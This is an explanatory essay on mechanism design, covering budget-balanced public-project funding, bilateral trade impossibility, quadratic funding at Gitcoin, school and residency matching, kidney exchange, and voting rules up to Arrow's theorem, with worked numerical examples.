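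### Why the budget doesn't balance

Changing the formula would not solve the problem, because Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that, under general conditions, only Clarke-Groves mechanisms are both strategy-proof and efficient. Under these mechanisms, as in the VCG proof, each person's gain is the total net benefit of the decision minus an amount that their own report can't affect.

A case with two people shows that such a mechanism can't always balance its budget. Let W be the net benefit of a bridge that costs 90. Ana gains W − a, where a depends only on Ben's value, and Ben gains W − b, where b depends only on Ana's. If no money enters or leaves, their gains must total W, so W = a + b.

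Now suppose each of them might value the bridge at 30 or at 70. W is 0 if both values are 30, 10 if they differ and 50 if both are 70. The two cases in which the values match involve the same two a's and the same two b's as the two cases in which they differ, so W should have the same total over each pair of cases. But the total is 50 for the matching cases and 20 for the others.

The budget can balance in special cases, such as when people's utility has a certain quadratic form. Green and Laffont found that if values are random, the average imbalance can become negligible as the group grows.

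The town can also return part of the tax, provided that each person's refund depends only on the other people's reports. Under Cavallo's rule, each of n people receives 1/n of the smallest total tax possible given what the others reported. This returns nearly all the money in a single-item auction with many bidders. It returns nothing in the bridge example, because Ana, Ben and Chloe could each have reduced the total tax to zero by reporting a different value.

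*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) proved that a rule can return almost all the tax on a public project if the group is large enough, which had been an open question since 2012. The rule bases each person's refund on an estimate that uses other people's reports in place of their own. It then estimates the error in that estimate, then the error in the correction, and so on. Even with a million people, it would go through only about ten rounds, after which the proof guarantees only that the remaining error per person is below about a third of the average report. People like Chloe may still lose by taking part.

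### Balancing the budget with beliefs

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, solved the budget problem in 1979 by requiring only that honesty be best on average. Each person receives the average benefit that their report brings to the others, calculated from how likely the others' values are. The others pay for this in equal shares, so the transfers always cancel out. A person's report affects only their own benefit from the decision and the payment they receive. Together, these equal the group's average benefit, which is largest when the report is true.

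Suppose Ana and Ben split the bridge's cost of 90 equally, and each is equally likely to value it at 30 or 70. They build it unless both values are 30. Ana receives a payment equal to Ben's average gain given her report. If she reports 70, they always build the bridge, and Ben is equally likely to lose 15 or gain 25, so she receives 5. If she reports 30, they build it only when Ben's value is 70. He then gains 25 half the time and nothing otherwise, so she receives 12.5. Ben's payment follows the same rule, and each person's payment comes from the other.

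If Ana reports her value honestly, she gains 21.25 on average when it is 70 but loses 3.75 on average when it is 30. Before learning her value, she expects to gain 8.75, so she would agree to these rules. If she could wait until she knew her value was 30, she would refuse.

The town also has to know the probabilities. For their main formula, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume that a person can't infer anything about anyone else's value from their own, a condition they call very restrictive. They prove that a weaker condition is enough when each person has a limited number of possible values, but they don't give such a simple formula for that case.

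### What happens when anyone can refuse

No other rules would work in this example if Ana and Ben could refuse to take part. A person who values the bridge at 70 can always claim to value it at 30. The bridge would then be built half the time, and each time they would gain 40 more than someone whose value really is 30. To make honesty the best strategy, the rules must therefore give them an average gain at least 20 higher than that person's, which must itself be at least zero. The average gain must then be at least 10 each, or 20 for the two of them, but the bridge's average net benefit is only 17.5.

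This is harder for larger groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone has to agree and values are independent, the probability that the group goes ahead with a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

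Suppose a project costs 40 per person and each person is equally likely to value it at 30 or 70. In a group of 100, the average value will be close to 50, so the project is almost certainly worth its cost. Let L be the probability that it goes ahead if a given person reports 30, and H the probability if they report 70. On average, the group can collect at most 30L from someone who reports 30 and at most 70H − 40L from someone who reports 70, because that person would otherwise report 30. For these payments to cover the cost, H must be at least five-thirds of L.

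Two people can do this, because a report of 70 makes the project certain and a report of 30 gives it an even chance. But in a group of 100, no rule can make the average person's report change the probability by more than about 8 percentage points. L can then be at most 12 per cent and H at most 20 per cent, so the project goes ahead at most 16 per cent of the time. In a group of 10,000, it goes ahead at most 1.6 per cent of the time.

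### One buyer and one seller

A sale between two people is difficult for the same reason, since either of them can walk away. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller and a buyer who each know privately what the object is worth to them. Suppose the ranges of their possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible. They prove that no mechanism can then make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless someone forces the two to take part or an outsider adds money.

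The proof is short if the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If every efficient trade takes place, a buyer with value v trades with probability v/100. By the argument behind revenue equivalence, this buyer's expected gain must be at least the area under that probability curve from 0 to v, which is v²/200. This averages 16.7 over all values. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least 16.7 on average. Together they must gain at least 33.3 on average, but efficient trade creates only 16.7, so an outsider would have to add the other 16.7.

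The VCG mechanism requires exactly this subsidy. If the buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 30, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 80, so the outsider pays the difference of 50.

Under the best possible rule without a subsidy, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. One way to achieve this is a *double auction*, in which both sides name a price and split the difference, as in Myerson's trading example. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for two-thirds of c plus 25, unless c is above 75, and a buyer with value v offers two-thirds of v plus 8.3, unless v is below 25. A seller with a cost of 60 therefore asks for 65 and a buyer with a value of 80 offers 61.7, so they don't trade, although a sale would have gained them 20 in total.

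The simplest alternative is a posted price. Somebody sets a price of 50 in advance, and the sale goes ahead if both sides accept it.

| Rule | How often a sale takes place | Average total gain | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every efficient trade | 50% | 16.7 | Needs an average subsidy of 16.7 |
| Trade if the value exceeds the cost by 25 | 28% | 14.1 | Depends on the traders' beliefs |
| Posted price of 50 | 25% | 12.5 | Misses sales on either side of 50 |

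The best rule captures 84 per cent of the possible gain even though it misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, because those sales have the least to gain. The posted price captures 75 per cent, and accepting or refusing it honestly is a dominant strategy. I would use the posted price in most real cases. The double auction reaches 14.1 only if both sides know the spread of values and settle on that equilibrium. It has infinitely many others, some of which produce no gain.

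A posted price can do worse with other spreads of values, but McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the possible gain. McAfee also suggests that the proportion lost tends to be largest when sellers have high costs, when there is little to gain from trade anyway.

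The impossibility theorem also has exceptions. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Efficient trade may also be possible if the good is divisible. The same is true if one side's information helps to predict the other's, since the rules can then include bets like those in Myerson's auction example. If the two sides can keep bargaining, they may eventually agree, but they lose something by the delay.

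The most important exception is a market with many traders, where the loss per trader shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Voluntary public projects, by contrast, become harder to fund as the group grows.

The theorem is also a reason for governments to be careful about which companies they sell licences to. If the wrong company gets a licence, the company that values it more may be unable to buy it later, because the two would then be a single buyer and a single seller with private values.

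### Quadratic funding

Clarke and Groves assumed that somebody had already chosen the project. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, wanted a scheme in which anyone could propose one and people would show their interest by giving money. Under *quadratic funding*, a project that receives gifts c₁, …, cₙ gets a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

A sponsor or the taxpayer pays the difference between this total and the gifts. A project with 100 gifts of 1 gets 10,000, of which 9,900 is subsidy. A project with one gift of 100 gets 100 and no subsidy, because its only supporter already has full incentive to pay for it.

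The formula follows from how much each person chooses to give. Let r be the square root of one person's gift and R the sum of everyone's square roots, so the project's total funding is F = R². Raising r by a tiny amount d costs the giver 2r·d and adds 2R·d to the project. The giver stops when one more unit of funding is worth r/R to them. These fractions add up to one across givers, so the givers together value the last unit at what it costs, which is the condition for an efficient amount.

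Suppose each of 100 people values a project with funding F at 2√F. The efficient amount is 10,000. Under quadratic funding, each person gives 1 in equilibrium and the project receives 10,000. If the project received only the gifts, people would stop giving once the total reached 1. Matching at a fixed rate helps much less than quadratic funding. New York City has matched small donations to candidates for local office at six to one, and at that rate this project would receive 49.

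Honest giving is not a dominant strategy here, since each person's best gift depends on what the others give. The result also requires people to be selfish, to have quasi-linear utility and to act independently. The organisers must be able to tell real people from false identities, and there must be enough tax money to cover the whole subsidy. In the example, each person would pay 99 in tax. Giving is voluntary, but people who don't care about the project might still have to pay the tax.

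Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, adopted the formula to support open-source software and other public goods. It can't draw on unlimited tax money, so it divides a fixed pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, in proportion to the subsidies the formula calls for. Suppose the pool is 5,000 and two projects have each raised 100, one from 100 gifts of 1 and the other from ten gifts of 10. The formula calls for subsidies of 9,900 and 900, so the projects receive 4,583 and 417 from the pool. Each new supporter of one project reduces the other's subsidy, and the proof of efficiency no longer applies.

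Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding spends too much if donors care about one another. If each of the 100 people in the example also counted 1 per cent of every other person's benefit as their own, the project would get 39,601, nearly four times the efficient amount. When the pool is fixed, close-knit groups can therefore draw money away from projects whose supporters don't know one another.

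Six of the eight volunteer organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said that the formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily, and one pointed out that donors don't have time to read every description. In late 2021, one project took about 65 per cent of the money in its category, according to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that an AI model compiled from Gitcoin's forum. In the next round, Gitcoin capped each project's share of the matching pool at 2.5 per cent.

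Miller and colleagues also designed a replacement that gives less weight to support from closely connected people. Organisers chose it for 89 per cent of Gitcoin funding rounds after its introduction and have used it to distribute over $4 million. It produced more total benefit than the original formula in the designers' own simulations. Weyl also helped invent quadratic funding, which makes the criticism of the original more convincing, but eight interviews and some simulations aren't enough to tell whether either formula picked the right projects.

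Gitcoin has since moved away from a single formula. In 2025 it announced that it would close the unit that built its grants software, because the unit's costs had exceeded its revenue. Later that year Gitcoin distributed about $1.8 million through six funding methods, only one of which was quadratic funding. A 2026 proposal on Gitcoin's forum would retire the general grants programme and its name.

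Quadratic funding and related schemes have given out more than $150 million on Ethereum, the blockchain network that Gitcoin serves. But dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues say in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* that after six years nobody has settled whose preferences should decide where the money goes or how to measure what it achieves.

### Choosing which requirement to drop

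The choice of mechanism depends mainly on whether the designer can compel people to take part and whether anyone outside the group can put money in or take it out. If an outside sponsor will pay, the designer can keep participation voluntary, as Gitcoin does for its donors. If an outsider can take the surplus, the Clarke-Groves tax can go to them, but the group loses that money. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the tax is 10, two-thirds of the bridge's net benefit of 15.

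If no outside party is involved and anyone can refuse to take part, some worthwhile deals won't happen, whatever rules the designer chooses. Two traders lose relatively little by using a posted price. A large group loses almost all the possible gains unless it can keep out people who don't pay, for example with a gate and an entrance fee. Buterin and colleagues object that fees also turn away people who would have cost almost nothing to serve.

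A state can use compulsory taxation instead, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences regards the theory as part of the justification. Compulsion stops people from refusing, but the state still has to find out whether the bridge is worth building. It can use the Clarke-Groves tax if it can accept wasting the surplus, or d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments if it knows how people's values are distributed. A majority vote wastes no surplus and doesn't require that knowledge, but it ignores how much each person cares. If Ana valued the bridge at 80, Ben at 25 and Chloe at 10, Ben and Chloe would vote against paying 30 each, even though the bridge is worth 115 in total.

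French villages needed everyone's agreement to enclose open fields or drain marshes. English villages didn't, and they made these improvements much earlier. The Academy's survey suggests that this may partly explain why English farm productivity grew faster between 1600 and 1800. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem would lead us to expect the delay in France, but the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule. The English rule must also have left some villagers in Chloe's position, paying for drainage that was worth less to them than their share of the cost.

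## Matching people to places without prices

Public schools don't sell places, and almost every country bans the sale of kidneys, so designers can't use payments there. Gibbard's theorem leaves only trivial strategy-proof rules when people may have any preferences over the outcomes, but matching theory assumes that each student cares only about their own school, not where anyone else goes. This assumption rules out enough preferences for useful strategy-proof rules to exist, though it is doubtful for parents who want their child to stay with friends.

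### Three procedures on one example

Ana, Ben and Chloe are applying to schools A, B and C, which have one seat each. Ana ranks the schools B, A, C, while Ben and Chloe both rank them A, B, C. Each school lists the students in order of priority. In American cities, priority usually depends on whether a child lives nearby or has a sibling at the school, and a lottery breaks ties. School A's list is Ana, Chloe, Ben, and school B's is Ben, Ana, Chloe. School C's list makes no difference here. *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) takes this example from the economist Alvin Roth.

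David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure called *deferred acceptance* in 1962. Students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants highest on its list, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice. Each school compares its new applicants with those it has kept, and may reject someone it kept earlier. The places become final when the rejections stop.

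1. Ana applies to B, while Ben and Chloe apply to A. School A keeps Chloe and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to B, which keeps him and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to A, which keeps her and rejects Chloe.
4. Chloe applies to B, which rejects her, and then to C, which has a free seat.

Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Chloe gets C. This is a *stable matching*, meaning that no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. The procedure always produces a stable matching, because a student who prefers another school to their own has already applied there and been rejected in favour of students higher on its list. After that, the school only replaces a student with someone higher on its list. When a school's list is a set of administrative priorities, economists call a breach of stability *justified envy*.

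In *top trading cycles*, students can trade a high priority at one school for a seat at another. An arrow runs from each student to their favourite school, and from each school to the student at the top of its list. Some of the arrows must form a loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school their arrow leads to, and the procedure repeats with the remaining students and seats. Here the arrows run from Ana to B, from B to Ben, from Ben to A and from A back to Ana. Ana gets B and Ben gets A, which leaves C for Chloe.

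The *Boston mechanism*, or immediate acceptance, assigns seats permanently in each round. The first round uses only first choices, the second fills any remaining seats using second choices, and so on. Ana gets B because nobody else listed it first. Chloe gets A because she is above Ben on A's list. Ben's second choice, B, is already full, so he goes to C.

| Procedure, with honest lists | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who has reason to object |
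|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | A (2nd choice) | B (2nd) | C (3rd) | Ana and Ben would rather swap |
| Top trading cycles | B (1st) | A (1st) | C (3rd) | Chloe is above Ben on A's list |
| Boston mechanism | B (1st) | C (3rd) | A (1st) | Ben is above Ana on B's list |

Ben can avoid C under the Boston mechanism by pretending that B is his first choice, since he is at the top of B's list. But then Ana loses B and ends up at C, because Chloe already has A. Ana would have done better to list A first. If Ana and Ben both lie, the result is the same as under deferred acceptance, but they have to guess each other's lists correctly to get there.

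### Why applicants can safely be honest

Under deferred acceptance, honesty is a dominant strategy for the students. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026) show in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* that, once everyone else's lists are fixed, Ben always gets the school he ranks highest from a set, called his *menu*, that his own list can't change. Ranking schools honestly therefore gets him his favourite school on the menu. To find the menu, we can leave Ben out and run deferred acceptance with the schools making offers and the students choosing among them. Ben's menu is every school that ends up with an empty seat or with a student it ranks below him.

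Without Ben, Ana takes B and Chloe takes A. Ben is above Ana on B's list, so B is on his menu. C is also on his menu because it is empty. A is not on his menu because he is below Chloe on A's list. He gets B, which he prefers to C, and no list he could submit would get him into A.

The menu works because, by a known result, a student who has no place in one stable matching has no place in any. Suppose Ben applied only to schools that aren't on his menu. The matching found without him would still be stable with him left unplaced, because each of those schools has filled its seats with students above him on its list. He would therefore have no place in any stable matching, so all of those schools would reject him.

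Now suppose he adds a school from his menu to the end of that list and still gets nothing. The other students' places would then form a stable matching without him. When schools make the offers, each school gets the best students it can have in any stable matching, so the added school would have an empty seat or a student it ranks below Ben. But then it would not have rejected him. Ben's applications therefore fail at every school off his menu and succeed at the first one on it.

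The schools have to make the offers in this test. If the students applied instead, leaving Chloe out would put Ana in B and Ben in A. Chloe is above Ben on A's list, so she would seem able to get A, but her application would set off the chain of rejections in steps 1 to 3 and she would lose the seat again.

Top trading cycles also gives each student a menu. After every loop that doesn't involve the student is removed, they can choose any school that is left. Ana and Ben can each have any of the three schools, but Chloe can have only C. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez explain that the seats a student misses would have gone to others whatever list the student submitted. But under the Boston mechanism, whether Ben can have B depends on where he lists it.

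### Why no stable rule works for both sides

Hospitals choosing doctors can misreport their preferences, unlike schools that follow fixed priorities. Suppose Ana prefers North hospital to South, and Ben prefers South to North. North prefers Ben, and South prefers Ana. One stable matching gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs.

When there are several stable matchings, a rule must choose one. If it picks the doctors' favourite, North can claim that it would accept only Ben, which leaves only the stable matching in which North gets Ben. If it picks the hospitals' favourite, Ana can list only North, which likewise guarantees her North. Roth proved in 1982 that no stable rule can prevent such lies on both sides. A designer can make honesty the best strategy only for the side that applies, but a hospital with several posts may gain by misreporting even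 when the hospitals make the offers.

### Stability against efficiency

In the school example, school A ranks Ana first and school B ranks Ben first, so no stable matching can give Ana a school she likes less than A or Ben a school he likes less than B. Ana and Ben must therefore have A and B between them, which leaves C for Chloe. If Ana and Ben get their first choices, Chloe has justified envy at A. The only stable matching puts Ana at A and Ben at B, even though both would like to swap, so no rule can always be both stable and efficient for the students.

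Blocking the swap counts as a loss only because the schools' lists are administrative rules, so only the students' welfare matters. If the lists expressed real preferences, the swap would harm the schools and wouldn't be a clear improvement. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez would choose the mechanism according to the reason for the priorities. In Turkey, universities rank applicants by a central examination and the law forbids justified envy, so deferred acceptance is the natural choice. In Columbus, Ohio, lotteries determined much of the order, and it is harder to justify letting a lottery number block a swap that two families want.

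Top trading cycles respects priorities about as well as an efficient rule can. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, proved that when each school has one seat, no other efficient and strategy-proof rule leaves less justified envy. When schools have more seats, top trading cycles still leaves less justified envy on average than letting students choose one at a time in a random order, which is how many universities allocate dormitory rooms.

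Chloe's application to A does her no good, because it pushes Ben out of A, Ben pushes Ana out of B, and Ana pushes Chloe out of A. Another approach, *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, asks students in advance whether they would waive a priority in such cases. If Chloe agrees, the operator removes A from her list and runs the procedure again. Ana keeps B, Ben keeps A, and Chloe goes to C as before. With more students, the operator repeats this until no such applications remain. Given the lists that people submit, agreeing never gives a student a worse place.

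However, the adjustment gives students a reason to lie. Suppose Ben's true order is A, C, B. With honest lists, Ana gets B, Chloe gets A and Ben gets C, and there is nothing to adjust. If Ben claims his order is A, B, C, the rejections form a cycle again, the operator removes A from Chloe's list, and Ben gets A. Chloe's consent lets Ben gain by lying, and she loses the seat at A that she would have had if he had been honest.

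### The market for new doctors

American hospitals used to compete for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, which economists call *unravelling*. By the 1940s, students typically signed contracts two years before starting work. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program, which fills about 20,000 jobs a year. Its organisers came up with deferred acceptance a decade before Gale and Shapley, but in their version hospitals made the offers. Li notes that the programme wrongly told students it was safe to rank hospitals honestly.

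By the mid-1990s students were openly discussing how to game the system, and the American Medical Student Association was calling for change. The programme commissioned a new design from Roth and Elliott Peranson, who describe it in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999). The new system, in which applicants make the proposals, first ran in March 1998.

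The theory didn't apply directly, because some applicants are couples who want jobs near each other and some jobs depend on others. With couples, there may be no stable matching. Roth and Peranson therefore tested the design on the real lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. In a simple market where hospitals make the offers, any applicant who can gain by lying can gain as much by leaving the less desirable jobs off their list. So Roth and Peranson removed from every applicant's list the job that applicant had got and everything below it, then ran the match again. They restored the full lists of those who didn't improve and repeated the process until the number of applicants who gained stopped falling.

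Under the old system, at most 11 to 22 applicants a year could have gained by shortening their lists. Under the new one, the limit was 0 to 9, or about 1 applicant in 10,000 by Li's summary. These applicants would have needed to know other people's lists, and anyone who cut their own list one place too short would have had no job. The change gave hospitals slightly more scope to manipulate, with at most 18 to 36 residency programmes a year able to gain, compared with 12 to 23 before.

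Switching systems changed the result for only about one applicant in 1,000. Roth and Peranson explain that applicants interview at a small fraction of the available programmes, which leaves few stable matchings in a large market. The redesign's main benefit was therefore that applicants could now be correctly advised to rank programmes honestly, though some still don't follow that advice.

The evidence for stability comes from comparing clearinghouses. Those that lasted have mostly produced stable matchings, while regions of the British National Health Service tried rules similar to Boston's for placing new doctors and eventually gave them up. Organisers didn't choose their rules at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the theory that a hospital and a doctor who prefer each other to their assigned matches have a reason to go around the system.

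### Boston and England

Boston parents had worked out how to use the school system's rules. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes a parents' group that advised members to put a popular school first only if they had a less popular one as a safe second choice. The district's own guide suggested considering less popular schools.

Other parents didn't know this. The researchers looked for families who listed as their second choice a school with more first-choice applicants than seats, a mistake they could identify without knowing a family's true preferences. Such a school fills up in the first round, so the second choice is always wasted. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed oversubscribed schools as both their first and second choices. Of these, 782 ended up without a place, and 63 of those 782 would have got a school on their list if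 they had left out the wasted choice.

That number is small for a whole city, but it includes only one kind of mistake. The researchers, who were advising the district, argued that a strategy-proof rule would protect families who didn't know how to rank schools strategically. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance.

*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (2009) points out that the old rule, the Boston mechanism, had one advantage because it let families show how strongly they preferred a school. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank the schools in the order A, B, C and nobody has priority, deferred acceptance gives each of them a one-in-three chance of A, however much they care. Under the Boston mechanism, if Chloe would be almost as happy at B, she can list it first and be sure of getting it, which leaves Ana and Ben each with an even chance of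 A.

England tested the fairness argument on a larger scale when it banned the Boston mechanism nationally in 2007. Before the ban, 49 local authorities used deferred acceptance and 16 used the Boston mechanism. Terrier, Pathak and Ren found in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance* (2026) that the change lowered school quality more for poorer pupils than for richer ones, mainly because fewer poor pupils got into selective schools. In the 2021 working paper, Terrier and colleagues suggest that richer parents had avoided listing the top schools for fear of wasting a choice, and that competition increased once it was safe to list them.

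*Centralized School Choice with Unequal Outside Options* finds the opposite pattern elsewhere. Under the Boston mechanism, students with a fallback option were more likely to list popular schools, and the gap disappeared after a switch to deferred acceptance. Which families the Boston mechanism favours thus seems to depend on who can safely risk listing a popular school. I would still choose deferred acceptance, and if a city wants more poor pupils in selective schools, it can give them priority there directly.

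### New York

New York's problem was different because, before 2003, each high school programme made its own offers. Students applied to up to five of more than 600 programmes, and three rounds of letters were too few to sort out the offers. About a fifth of students got several offers in the first round, and half got none. Programmes could see where students had ranked them, and some considered only those who had put them first. Some schools also hid seats so that they could fill them later.

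The new system used deferred acceptance, let students rank up to 12 programmes and made each student a single offer in its main round. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017) compared the new system's first year with the old system's last year in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*.

| | Old system, 2002–03 | New system, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the comparison | 70,358 | 66,921 |
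| Placed by officials after all other rounds | 26,098 | 7,143 |
| Enrolled at a different public school from the one assigned | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

The students' lists suggest that they liked the new schools enough to make up for the longer journeys. The researchers estimated families' preferences from the lists and compared the new system with two benchmarks. The first sent every student to the nearest school with room, and the second was the assignment with the highest possible total welfare. The new system achieved 80 per cent of the welfare gain from the first to the second.

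Deferred acceptance did not find the best stable matching for students, because the lottery that breaks ties creates priorities that can block harmless swaps. Fixing that would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the 80 percent, and giving up stability for full efficiency would have added another 2.7. The conflict between stability and efficiency, which theorists have studied for decades, hurt New York's students far less than the lack of coordination had. The three researchers, two of whom had helped design the system, assume that the lists were mostly honest, but the fall in the number of students whom officials had to place doesn't depend on that assumption.

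The limit of 12 choices weakens the guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. If Chloe could list only two schools in the earlier example, honestly listing A and B would leave her without a place, and she would do better to include C.

### College admissions in China

Chinese provinces, where about 10 million students a year take the college entrance examination, have also moved towards deferred acceptance. Most provinces once used a version of the Boston mechanism, in which a high-scoring student who narrowly missed their first choice could find every other good college full. Beginning with Hunan in 2001, provinces switched to *parallel* admissions, which divide each student's list into bands. Within a band, places are provisional, as in deferred acceptance, but they become final before the next band is considered.

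This is the Boston mechanism when each band holds one college, and deferred acceptance when one band holds the whole list. Longer bands therefore make it safer for students to rank colleges honestly, though a student who fills a band with out-of-reach colleges can still find the next band's colleges full. In a theoretical analysis, the economist Yan Chen and a co-author found that every province that had dropped the old rule had moved to one that was more stable and harder to manipulate. In 2026 a professional society gave Chen an award for work that had a lasting influence on the reform, according to the citation in Roth (2026), *Market Design Impact Award to Yan Chen*.

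If every college ranks applicants by the same exam score, stability and efficiency no longer conflict. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles then both give the same result as letting students choose in order of their scores.

### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative willing to give one, but the relative's blood type or the patient's antibodies make the transplant impossible. In a *kidney exchange*, two or more such pairs trade donors. If Ana has blood type A and her husband type B, while Ben has type B and his sister type A, Ana can receive a kidney from Ben's sister, and Ben can receive one from Ana's husband.

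In 2004 Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed organising these trades with a version of top trading cycles. According to Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, their proposal led to the New England Program for Kidney Exchange. Doctors had to keep the loops, or *cycles*, short. If Ana's husband gave his kidney first and Ben's sister then changed her mind, Ana would have lost her donor and got nothing, and no court would force the sister to donate. Surgeons therefore usually operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time. A three-way cycle needs six operations at once, and most programmes allow nothing longer. If swaps involve only two pairs, a computer can quickly find the largest number of transplants, but allowing cycles of three makes the problem NP-hard, like choosing winners in a large package auction.

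*Chains* avoid simultaneous surgery. A chain starts with someone who gives a kidney to a stranger and wants nothing in return. The recipient's relative gives to the next patient, whose relative gives to the one after that. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the chain stops, but the next pair still has its donor and can join another exchange. Hospitals can therefore spread the surgeries over months, and some chains have included dozens of transplants.

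In the early 2020s, kidney exchanges provided roughly 1,000 transplants a year in the United States, out of about 6,000 from living donors. Exchanges could provide many more if hospitals submitted all their pairs. Pairs with a type O donor are especially valuable, since people of any blood type can receive a type O kidney, but hospitals can often match these pairs themselves and send a national programme only the pairs that are hard to match.

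Suppose North hospital has two pairs that could swap with each other. The first could also swap with one pair at South hospital, and the second with another pair there, but the two South pairs can't swap with each other. If North submits its pairs to the programme, all four patients can get kidneys, but if it arranges its own swap, only two can. North's patients do equally well either way, so even a small fee or delay gives North a reason to withhold its pairs. North has a stronger reason if South has only the pair that can swap with North's first pair, because the programme can then arrange only one swap. If it chooses the one with South, North gets one transplant instead of two.

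A programme can remove the second problem by guaranteeing each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. To solve the first, it has to reward hospitals for submitting pairs that are easy to match, for example by giving their other patients priority. In 2019 Nikhil Agarwal and several colleagues found that American hospitals were arranging most exchange transplants themselves. They estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase the number of transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. Either the government would have to require hospitals to take part, or the programmes would have to reward hospitals better and insurers would have to change how they pay for exchanges.

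## Choosing one option by vote

An election has one result for everybody, so voters can't each care only about their own outcome, as matching theory assumes students do. Payments are usually ruled out too, because the law forbids buying votes. Gibbard's theorem then applies in full, and the designer has to choose which imperfection to accept.

### One electorate, different winners

Suppose 100 people must choose one of three options, A, B or C. Forty of them, the A voters, rank the options A, B, C from best to worst. The 25 B voters rank them B, A, C, and the 35 C voters rank them C, B, A.

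Under *plurality voting*, which Britain uses for general elections, each person votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 40 votes, against 35 for C and 25 for B.

Under *instant-runoff voting*, also known as ranked-choice or preferential voting, people rank the options. If no option has a majority of first-place votes, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to the voter's next choice. Here B drops out, its 25 ballots go to A, and A beats C by 65 to 35.

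The C voters like A least, and under both rules they can keep A from winning by putting B first. Under plurality, 16 of them are enough, because B then beats A by 41 to 40. Under instant-runoff voting, six are enough. B then has 31 first places and C has 29, so C drops out, its ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40.

In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet suggested comparing the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B wins under this *majority comparison*. The C voters no longer have a reason to lie, but the A voters do. If all 40 claim to rank the options A, C, B, then C seems to beat B by 75 to 25. A still beats C by 65 to 35 and B still beats A by 60 to 40, so no option beats both of the others.

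Every option now loses to another, a situation called a *Condorcet cycle*. A common way to break a cycle is to choose the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. A's worst defeat is by 20 votes, C's by 30 and B's by 50, so the lie gets A elected. Cycles can also arise from honest ballots. If the 40 really ranked B last, a majority would prefer some other option to whichever one the group chose.

The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 125 points, against 105 for A and 70 for C. If 25 of the 40 A voters put B last, A wins with 105 points to B's 100 and C's 95. But if all 40 do so, C, their least preferred option, wins with 110. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) reports that when someone told Jean-Charles de Borda, who devised the method, that it encouraged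 such tricks, he replied that it was only for honest men.

| Rule | Winner if all are honest | Who can gain by misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 16 or more C voters, by voting for B |
| Instant-runoff | A | 6 or more C voters, by putting B first |
| Majority comparison, narrowest defeat breaks cycles | B | 26 or more A voters, by putting B last |
| Borda count | B | 21 to 34 A voters, by putting B last |

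### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1950 whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a sensible ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions, in their modern form, are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where they put anything else. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
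- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose ranking of any two options always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. Plurality fails independence. With honest ballots it ranks A above B, but if the C voters move B above C, it ranks B above A, even though no voter has changed whether they prefer A or B.

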